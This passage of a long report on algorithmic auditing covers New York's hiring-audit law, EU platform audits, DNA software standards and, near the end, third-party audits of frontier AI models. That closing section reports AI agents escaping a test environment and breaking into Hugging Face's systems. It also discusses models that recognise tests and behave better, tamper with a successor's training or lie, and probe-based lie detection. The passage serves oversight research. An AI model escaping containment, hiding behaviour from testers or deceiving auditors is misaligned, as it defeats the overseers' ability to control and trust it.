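The published audit would show perfect equality. The technical paper *Local Law 144* (2023) warned of this kind of problem before enforcement began. It argued that neither the median nor the average scores in an earlier draft could reliably detect bias, and found the same weakness in data from a real recruitment tool.

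### Complying without publishing anything

Few employers posted audits. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black found results from five companies for *NYC AI Audit Law*. *Null Compliance* found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. An industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, much of which includes automated scoring.

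The other 98% may not have broken the law. It applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, which under the city's rules means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. A company that gives equal weight to a software score, a work sample and an interview could conclude that it doesn't need an audit. It makes that decision itself and doesn't have to disclose it. Other employers stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided these tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

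Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from one that is breaking the law, a situation called "null compliance." Journalists and researchers can count the audits that exist, but they can't tell how many required audits are missing.

The narrow definition was a defeat for campaigners. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. In public comments on the rules, civil society groups, employers and auditors disagreed about the law's scope and about what made an auditor independent, according to a study cited by Gerchick and colleagues. Industry lobbying helped narrow the definition and keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits. Civil rights advocates had also tried to shape the text, and some later criticised the result. *Auditing the Audits*, whose lead author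 works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), calls the audits inadequate as evaluations of bias.

### What the published audits left untested

Posting an audit doesn't necessarily mean that a tool treats groups similarly, either. In the study by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. *Null Compliance* had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, but a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so many audits can include a low one even when most ratios are high.

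Most audits were also missing information about the applicants. Many people don't state their race or sex, and the law lets auditors leave them out of the calculation as long as the report says how many there were. This happened in 83% of the audits, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants succeeded, and *x* other applicants didn't state their group, the true selection rate must lie between these limits:

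*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose 60 more people had applied in the earlier example without giving their sex. If all 60 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/160, or 25%, and their impact ratio would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. If the software had advanced all 60, the ratio would be 1.25. When missing applicants are assigned this way, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

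An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same product. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington appeared to contain the same results for software from HireVue, which had earlier required a non-disclosure agreement for access to its ORCAA report. A JetBlue applicant couldn't tell how many of the people in the figures had applied to JetBlue. If an employer has too little data, the auditor can use test data. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, which on average gives every group the same result regardless of how the software scores real applicants.

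*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An average across jobs may hide a problem in one of them. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass a bias audit while discriminating by race and role.

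### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it relied on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff phoned test complaints in to the city's hotline and that 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

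The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence. The 32 names came from publications by the ACLU and researchers at Cornell University, so both reviews depended on outside auditors. Since all 32 companies had posted something, neither review could catch an employer that had posted nothing.

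The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a department that most complaints don't reach will see few violations. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced the ones with the matching HireVue results. It gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, although its account of the numbers agrees with DLA Piper's.

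Enforcement may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. As a federal official in 2021, he contradicted Facebook's account of why it shut out the New York University researchers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

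The firms that audit online platforms under the Digital Services Act mostly learned their methods in finance. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox*, published by Srba and three co-authors in April 2026, compares the public versions of these four audit reports, which cover August 2023 to June 2024.

The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. They inspected documents, settings and samples of code, watched staff carry out procedures, interviewed managers and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods work well for a company's payment approvals, which should operate the same way unless somebody changes them, but less well for a recommendation system, which keeps changing as it learns from its users.

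| Platform and auditor | Do users control their recommendations? | Can the platform tell who is a minor? | Do advertisers target people by sensitive data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Reported "reasonable accuracy" but no method or error rate | Checked that advertisers can't select sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Accepted the age that users had stated | Relied on contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data |
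| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because of an open European Commission case | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

YouTube's auditors ran the best test of recommendations because they looked at what the system produced, though they didn't say how much the results changed. On Facebook, a setting that did nothing could have passed the audit if it was easy to find. The age test is weaker still. The Act bans advertising to minors based on profiles of them, but the audit counts a 14-year-old who tells Facebook she is 19 as an adult.

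TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not test something, while YouTube received positive ones without supporting figures. Comparing only the conclusions would therefore make TikTok look worse because its auditor was more open about the limits of its tests. The EU's audit rules allow such differences because they require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence without specifying how much is enough. Auditors also depend on information from the platform, which can be wrong. An earlier study found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

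The confidential versions of the reports may contain some of the missing methods and figures. These were also the first audits under the Act, and later ones may be better.

Srba and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users. In their example, one set of accounts claims to belong to people aged 14 to 17 and another to people aged 18 to 25, with the same range of interests. Software operates each account for up to an hour a day over 20 days and counts the advertisements that match the account's interests. If the minors' accounts don't see significantly fewer, Srba and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors. That conclusion goes too far, because a test with too few accounts can easily miss a real difference. Srba and colleagues research such methods, and they concede that current versions are artificial and hard to repeat. Even so, such a test would examine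 what the platform does to its users, which most of the official audits did not. It doesn't need the platform's permission or the internal data that researchers can now request under Article 40.

### DNA software and a standard that permits almost anything

More detailed rules help only if they require the right tests. ASB 018, the American standard for testing forensic DNA software, is detailed, but Jin and colleagues found that laboratories can meet it without setting any limits on the software's use.

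Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many and enters that number, the sample data and a suspect's DNA profile into software that calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if an unknown person did. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

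The five audit reports in the study all concern one program, STRmix. Two of them gave the program the true number of people in each sample, which no analyst on a real case would know. When New York City's laboratory used analysts' estimates instead, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the program missed some people whose DNA was present. Maryland's laboratory never stated what results it expected, but it concluded that the software had performed "as expected" after recording a false positive rate as high as 1.3% and a false negative rate as high as 16%.

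The wording of the standard allows this because laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and they can do both with very little testing. The standard also doesn't require them to write down in advance what result would count as a failure.

Jin and colleagues read each requirement as generously as they could. Only Maryland claimed that its report complied with ASB 018, and three of the other four reports were older than the standard. The public database held only these five reports, although at least 91 American laboratories use STRmix. The study therefore establishes what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it. Two of the study's authors testify as expert witnesses in cases of this kind, so they have both experience with the question and a stake in the answer.

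Like the hiring and platform audits, the DNA audits mostly test the software without the people who use it. An employer's cut-off score can lead to unequal interview rates even when the ratings are equal, and an analyst who guesses wrong can get a bad answer from a good program. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, contrast this with aerospace, where auditors test the whole system for faults that arise only when its parts work together. They cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% examine the full system.

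### Audit washing and the case for a weak duty

Critics argue that a weak audit law can be worse than none because it lets a company advertise a result that its audit didn't establish. This has happened under Local Law 144. One vendor said its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit didn't state how many applicants were in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and showed every result in green. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had given a failing result.

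Showing that such claims misled anyone is harder. Nobody has measured whether job applicants trust an employer more because it posted an audit. The best evidence is from the DNA cases, where one federal court counted a program's compliance with ASB 018 and similar standards as a reason to admit its results.

The main reply is that even a weak audit requirement creates records, a profession and a basis for stricter rules. Without Local Law 144, Gerchick and colleagues would not have had the 116 audits they assembled into a public dataset, and the Comptroller would not have had 32 companies to check. But these records are fragile. The city keeps no central collection, some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

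An auditing profession has also formed, with at least 11 firms publishing audits under the law. Some go beyond its requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds checks on how a company governs its software and assesses its risks. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the software their firm, Eticas, built to produce these audits and the flaws they noticed in the law while building it. Such firms know better than most legislators where the rules fail, but they also need employers to hire them again next year, so being stricter than a competitor is risky.

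Stricter rules are the least certain part of the response. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file every audit with the regulator, keep old versions online and cover more groups of people. New York has promised better enforcement but has not adopted these recommendations. In June 2026, Nelson Mullins (2026) still described the same three duties of audit, summary and notice, under a heading about "Enforcement Gaps".

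## Which features of an audit predicted uptake

Few employers have published an audit under New York's hiring law, whereas one uninvited report led LAION to take its main dataset offline the same day. Eight features might explain such differences:

- Named target: the audit identifies a particular product, model or dataset and its owner.
- Reproducible number: the audit gives a rate or a count, and other people can repeat the work behind it.
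- Secure access: the owner could not have stopped the audit without breaking the law or withdrawing the product from everybody.
- Legal exposure: existing law clearly forbade what the audit found.
- Cheap remedy: the owner could fix or drop what the audit criticised without losing a product or income that it depended on.
- Press partner: a news organisation did the audit, helped to build its tools, published its findings first or put them to the owner.
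- Public body: a government agency had its own data on such systems and the authority to test them or act.
- Self-search: people could look up their own picture, work or records, or try the system on themselves.

In the table, "partly" means that only half of a definition applies or that the answer is arguable, and "no" includes cases with no evidence either way.

| Audit | Named target | Reproducible number | Secure access | Legal exposure | Cheap remedy | Press partner | Public body | Self-search | What followed |
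|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS scores, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | A court ordered cautions; Wisconsin still uses the scores |
| Gender Shades, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Vendors improved their products; NIST tested for similar gaps |
| Retest naming Amazon, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Amazon disputed the findings |
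| MegaPixels, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | From 2021 | Hosts withdrew datasets; copies stayed in use |
| ImageNet Roulette, 2019 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | ImageNet announced removals from a review already under way |
| Tiny Images, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | The creators withdrew the dataset |
| Facebook ads and Instagram feeds, 2020–21 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Facebook obstructed both projects, which probably helped the case for Article 40 |
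| Twitter's crop, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Twitter dropped the automatic crop |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | LAION kept the dataset online |
| Have I Been Trained?, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Stability AI promised to respect opt-outs |
| Dutch student grants, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | The agency dropped its rule; the government announced compensation |
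| LAION-5B, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | LAION withdrew and cleaned the dataset |
| Uber drivers' pay, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No recorded change to pay |

In seven of the 13 cases, the owner made a change that the audit probably helped bring about: *Gender Shades*, MegaPixels, Tiny Images, Twitter, Have I Been Trained?, the Dutch grants and LAION-5B. Such changes were most closely associated with a cheap remedy. They followed seven of the ten audits whose remedy was at least partly cheap, and none of the other three. Having a press partner made a smaller difference, with changes after five of the eight audits that had one and two of the five that didn't. Having a fully reproducible number made hardly any difference, with changes after four of the seven audits that had one and three of the six that didn't.

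Even the result for cheap remedies could be luck. If cost had no bearing on the outcome, the three audits without a cheap remedy would all be among the six failures about 7% of the time. But the table has seven features that could have matched the outcomes by chance, not counting whether the audit named a target, which all 13 did. If each had a 7% chance of fitting this well by accident, the chance that at least one would is about 40%. Hindsight may also have biased the judgments of cost, since a remedy looks cheaper once the owner has adopted it.

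The choice of cases is a bigger problem. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents *Gender Shades*, Twitter's crop and the Dutch grant checks as examples of successful auditing, and much of the literature covers the same few cases. Audits that went unnoticed are rarely studied again. The table also leaves out audits that never started because the auditors couldn't get any data, which makes secure access look less important than it is. Zaccour and colleagues consider successful third-party audits relatively rare and blame this largely on poor access.

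### Comparing similar audits

In August 2018, the three face analysis companies that *Gender Shades* had named made fewer errors on darker-skinned women than the two it had not named. The three had also received the paper privately and knew when the findings would come out, and each could see that its competitors were in the same position, so the comparison can't separate the effect of naming a company from that of advance notice or competition.

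The following year the auditors named Amazon in a study that has the same entries as *Gender Shades* in all eight feature columns, and Amazon attacked it. So none of the eight features explains the difference in response. Part of the explanation may be that Amazon was already defending its sales to the police, and accepting the findings would have helped the campaign against those sales. Amazon also said it had improved the product before the study came out, so a company's public rejection of an audit doesn't mean it left the fault unfixed.

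The two LAION audits are the most similar pair, since both examined the same kind of public table from the same owner and gave figures that others could check. Only the second succeeded, and an easy remedy cannot explain why. The first team had asked for a stricter licence, which would have taken LAION little effort, while the second report led it to withdraw its main dataset for eight months. Unlike the first, the second audit exposed LAION to legal risk and had a press partner. The legal risk is the more likely cause, but Stable Diffusion had also made LAION's data famous by 2023, so a scandal would have reached more people.

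Either of two differences between Twitter and Facebook could account for the outcome. Facebook could shut out the researchers, while Twitter could not block the tests. The advertising system the researchers were studying was also Facebook's main business, whereas Twitter could drop the crop without losing anything it sold.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon an algorithm, and it suggests another reason for Twitter's response. Twitter acknowledged the complaints publicly and at once, which made it easier to hold the company to a promise. Zoom, by contrast, responded privately when a complaint went viral that its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin. It invited the complaint's author to a call, which reassured him, but nobody else could tell what the company had agreed to do. The study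 found that complaints settled in private were less likely to lead to change. However, it relied on public documents, so it would have missed some repairs that companies made quietly.

Facebook did change its practices after another set of audits. A settlement with the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing adverts, a result that Birhane and colleagues trace to the work of ProPublica and The Markup. Housing discrimination was already illegal, whereas no law at the time required Facebook to show researchers how political advertisers chose their audiences. As with LAION, the same owner responded differently when the audit exposed it to action under existing law. But enforcement was not automatic. Raji and colleagues report that it took repeated audits to reveal that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing adverts after it had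 said it would stop.

ImageNet's own review and *ImageNet Roulette* are both possible causes of the same removal, but the review came first. The artwork's large audience suggests that letting people look themselves up is a good way to spread a finding, but it doesn't suggest that this makes a system's owner act. Uber's drivers could also examine their own records, but their pay did not change.

### What other studies of audits found

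Birhane and colleagues concluded from their review that audits seldom change anything. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms, while some form of "bias" appeared in 32.5%. Many of the researchers measured a problem without asking anyone in particular to fix it. Audits led to change more often when they named the target and said what it should do.

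Birhane and colleagues found the most impressive results in journalism, but concluded that the type of auditor mattered less than the choice of target, the goal and how the auditor communicated the findings. These can both be true if journalists succeed because of working methods that others can copy. But the comparison favoured the journalists. It compared two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field with every paper that met the study's criteria at a range of academic conferences. It also counted media coverage, which a newsroom provides for itself, as a possible impact.

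*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, shows that being invited doesn't guarantee results either. Of the 152 people in the field who replied, 56 had worked on an audit, and only 11 of those had done one without a contract with the owner. 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the owner never made. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 had no commitment from the owner to fix problems by a set date. Among all respondents, 89% agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems unless they face public pressure. That figure reflects the opinions of a group that included 65 advocates, but it is consistent with what happened to the Tiny Images and Microsoft datasets once reporters started asking questions.

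Raji and colleagues drew on older kinds of audit, where the evidence is better. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when they worked for the firms they inspected. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had visited before. Both findings are good reasons to keep auditors independent, but they concern accuracy, and companies can still ignore an accurate audit. The Uber audit drew on detailed records and had no recorded effect on pay, while Twitter dropped its automatic image crop after users ran tests that exaggerated the racial gap.

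The same people wrote much of this research and carried out some of the audits. Raji co-wrote the *Gender Shades* retest, Birhane and colleagues' review, the survey and the study of other industries. The retest is also the review's main evidence for naming a target, so these works can't count as independent confirmations of one finding. Auditors also report their own influence, as Buolamwini did in her thesis. They know their work best, but they have an interest in how influential it appears.

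### Withdrawals, lasting tests and laws

Owners withdrew datasets quickly when they could decide alone. The creators of Tiny Images had little to lose, LAION faced legal risk, and in both cases a news organisation was waiting for an answer. Withdrawal did not require a public body to agree or people to have a way to find themselves in the data.

Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern outside image datasets. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms in their study, most of them voluntarily. Two weeks after an Associated Press report, Oregon's human services department decided to end a pilot programme that predicted child maltreatment, which it had spent four years on. Court challenges took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent about 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care.

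An owner that withdraws a system quickly may do nothing about the harm it has already caused. In most of the cases where organisations stopped using an algorithm, they did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. British exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they replaced all the A-level grades an algorithm had assigned.

To last, a test needs an institution that can repeat it. *Data Patching* (2026) lists three conditions that make audits of this kind workable: a standard to judge the system by, someone who must answer for the system, and a system with clear limits that doesn't keep changing. NIST's face recognition tests meet all three, because a named developer submits a particular version of its software and NIST tests it using a published method.

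Outside auditors of online platforms rarely have these advantages. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits of the app. The original auditors had often not released their code or the videos TikTok had recommended to them, and TikTok had since changed its recommendations and the structure of its web pages. If a new result differed, nobody could tell whether the algorithm had changed or people were posting different videos. Publishing the code and data would help, but someone would still have to keep updating the software. A public body with its own staff matters most for this upkeep. The difficulty of repeating audits is also why a reproducible number can contribute to a lasting test, even though having one did little to predict whether owners changed their products.

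Raji and colleagues write that *Gender Shades*, which also influenced NIST's work, directly informed P7013, a standards project of the engineering association IEEE on software that analyses faces. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) uses the example of workplace safety to argue that an audit's strength depends on the institutions supporting it. Safety inspectors can rely on certifying bodies and government agencies, but he found nothing equally rigorous for AI.

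Legislators and judges, by contrast, used audits as examples in arguments others were already having, as with Article 40, the COMPAS ruling and California's training-data law. New York's hiring law has no documented link to any particular outside audit.

A failed audit can therefore help a campaign for a law, as the two that Facebook obstructed probably did. Campaigners also need to know who has the power to act. Johnson and colleagues report that Senator Ron Wyden questioned Oregon's officials about racial bias immediately after the Associated Press story. The table omits the feature that seems to matter most for a legal duty, which is a lawmaker, court or campaign group that already wants to act and can use the audit. Without one, even a precise finding may have no legal effect for years.

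### Why measurable demands last longer

Buolamwini asked for smaller gaps in error rates and a halt to police use of face recognition. NIST made measuring those gaps a permanent practice, but Congress did not impose the halt. Artists who wanted developers to ask permission got a way to opt out instead. New York's legislators required employers to publish impact ratios, but set no ratio at which an employer must stop using the software.

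Auditors themselves also favor quantitative methods. *Who Audits the Auditors?* found that the four most common methods were all of this kind, such as checking whether the training data represented different groups. About 77% of the auditors examined accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, but only 51% looked at whether people had a working way to report harm. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue, said in an interview for the paper that she worried legislators would define an audit too narrowly. Her concern seems to apply to New York's rules, under which a tool can count as treating men and women equally even when nearly all the interviews go to men.

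A measurement also lets an organisation respond without deciding whether it should use the system at all. When independent researchers found flaws in sepsis-prediction software made by the health records company Epic, the company rebuilt it and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. That was a sensible response to a tool that worked badly, but improving accuracy is a much weaker response when critics object to a tool's purpose, because a more accurate surveillance system, for example, may do more harm.

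Companies can use a good score to draw attention away from other problems. Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs, claimed 100% accuracy for every demographic group, using a method with which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested and criticised face recognition. Even if the score was correct, it had no bearing on whether Clearview had a right to the photographs, which was the subject of legal actions in several places. Raji and colleagues also cite criticism that Twitter, Facebook and HireVue concentrated on fairness measures and neglected privacy, misinformation and whether their products worked.

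Once a law requires an audit, the people who carry it out may narrow it further. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* predicts that established auditing firms, standards bodies and investors will shape the new industry. Auditing firms know how to check that a company followed a procedure. According to Mökander, activists audit to expose injustice and provoke a reaction, while professional firms audit to provide comfort. A law that gives the work to those firms may keep the activists' measurements but drop their aim of exposing injustice.

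Demands to stop using a system do sometimes succeed. Twitter's crop and the Dutch scoring rule are no longer in use, and the 24 abandoned algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study are evidence against the claim that institutions accept only technical repairs. They don't imply a 60% success rate, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned if at least one user had given it up. For example, some police departments stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, while others kept it.

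A measurement seems more likely to last than a decision to stop using a system, which the next manager or government may reverse. Measurement needs staff, a budget and regular reports, and vendors with good results have a reason to defend it. Demands to stop using a system also provoke opposition from people who want it. In the United States, police unions and conservative groups paid for lobbying against bans on face recognition. In one survey, 60% of Indian respondents supported using it to identify protesters.

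Critics who reject an AI system outright can use existing rights to make that rejection last, without turning it into a score. A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using an algorithm that looked for benefit fraud because it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. A lower error rate would not have answered that objection. Birhane and colleagues argue that audits cannot capture some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance or the concentration of corporate power, so these harms call for moral or rights-based arguments.

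## Third-party auditing of frontier AI models, 2022–2026

Someone has to test a frontier model to learn whether it would deceive its own developer, because rights-based arguments can't show this. Earlier auditors could usually try the product, download the data or ask for people's records, but frontier developers keep their training data secret, change their models often, and use the strongest ones internally before customers can try them.

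In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody could have discovered this risk by using OpenAI's public products. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because it covers only a narrow set of "critical safety incidents" and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

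External testers used to examine a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late and too narrow. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by querying the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion, since seven weeks later it announced an agreement to work inside OpenAI. But the Hugging Face break-in supports at least the first two points.

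### How much access an audit needs

Developers resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and users' data. Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from that access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors and varied three resources: how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was, as a proxy for computing power.

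A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers. Probes with the least access used only the model's answer. The next level added the model's raw score or the probabilities of its words, and further levels added the numbers from the hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output.

| What the probe had to find | Models audited | Gain from more access | Gain from more queries |
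|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | Average error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Whether the developer had substituted the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Detection score rose by about 0.19, from 0.50 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Whether a language model's reply was a lie | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first visible hidden layer added 0.13 to the detection score | Added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

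The detection score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie or substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Access mattered least for the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which any user can collect. Suppose an auditor queries a model about *m* people from each group, and the model says yes to about half of them. The standard error of the measured gap, a measure of its uncertainty, is

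√(0.25/*m* + 0.25/*m*) = √(0.5/*m*)

The uncertainty is 0.10 with 50 people per group and 0.05 with 200, so halving it takes four times as many queries. That is why *Gender Shades* needed only public interfaces and a good set of photographs.

The auditor's level of access mattered most where the developer might cheat. A company that recognises an auditor's query could return an answer the model gave to some other input, which is a form of audit washing. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess whether this had happened, however many queries they made. Faking the outputs of the hidden layers as well is harder, because they have to fit both the input and the answer.

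In the lie detection task, more data could make up for some of an auditor's missing access, but not all of it. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor might not need a company's most sensitive material for this task.

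The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama or Mistral gave one answer in neutral conditions and another under pressure, the probes performed close to chance, and extra data or access sometimes made them worse. This is the more worrying result for frontier models, because their auditors want to find forms of deception that nobody has labelled yet.

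Regulators can't determine from these results how much access to require, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and the probes were trained to detect lying using models that had been told to lie. But the results do show that a rule specifying access alone is incomplete. A company could reasonably offer more queries instead of a view of the model's internals for a fairness audit, but not for an audit of whether the company is faking its answers.

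### When findings expire

An audit also needs a model that stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit after a year to see how much of the first result still held. Facchini asked language models to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch was the same in all 216 profiles, but the founder's name and university varied. Each model judged every profile 25 times, and the project took 248,400 queries in total.

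Facchini audited four models in September 2025. By September 2026, two had been retired by their companies and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still ran under the same name. Given the same prompts, it gave founders from elite universities about four fifths as much extra money as it had in the first audit.

Version drift occurs when a provider keeps a model but changes how it runs, for example by adjusting its safety filters. Product drift occurs when the provider replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer could keep using the old name and get a new model. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but gave less than promised in both cases that Facchini could check. New York's hiring law, by contrast, lets an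 employer rely on a bias audit for a year.

The preference for elite universities persisted, although its measured size changed. It appeared every time Facchini tested a model on the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch in October 2026. Facchini recommends auditing several models of the same kind, labelling every response with the version that produced it, and repeating an audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date.

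The evidence for version drift comes from one model, and Facchini did not record which version had answered in 2025. Facchini also developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. Safety findings may be less durable than the finding that models prefer elite universities, because models probably share that preference through similar training data. If a fault comes from a model's own training, a clean result for that model is weak evidence about its successor.

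Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would occasionally do a thorough review of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would check for smaller changes between reviews.

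### Plans for outsiders and plans for insiders

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design for audits by people whom the audited company had not invited. It included a national incident-reporting system, so that auditors would know where to look, and an oversight board to accredit them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) addressed the narrower problem that companies can sue independent researchers or close their accounts. It asked AI companies to promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. Such promises would have helped the New York University researchers whose accounts Facebook closed.

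In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for good-faith research by auditors who follow established practice. But their main plan depends on confidential access and covers the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

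Auditors would also face limits. Companies would have to use standard contracts, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board already does something similar for firms that audit listed companies.

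The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that have since agreed to assess OpenAI. They stand to gain from wider demand for audits, but the inspections and waiting periods would also apply to them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

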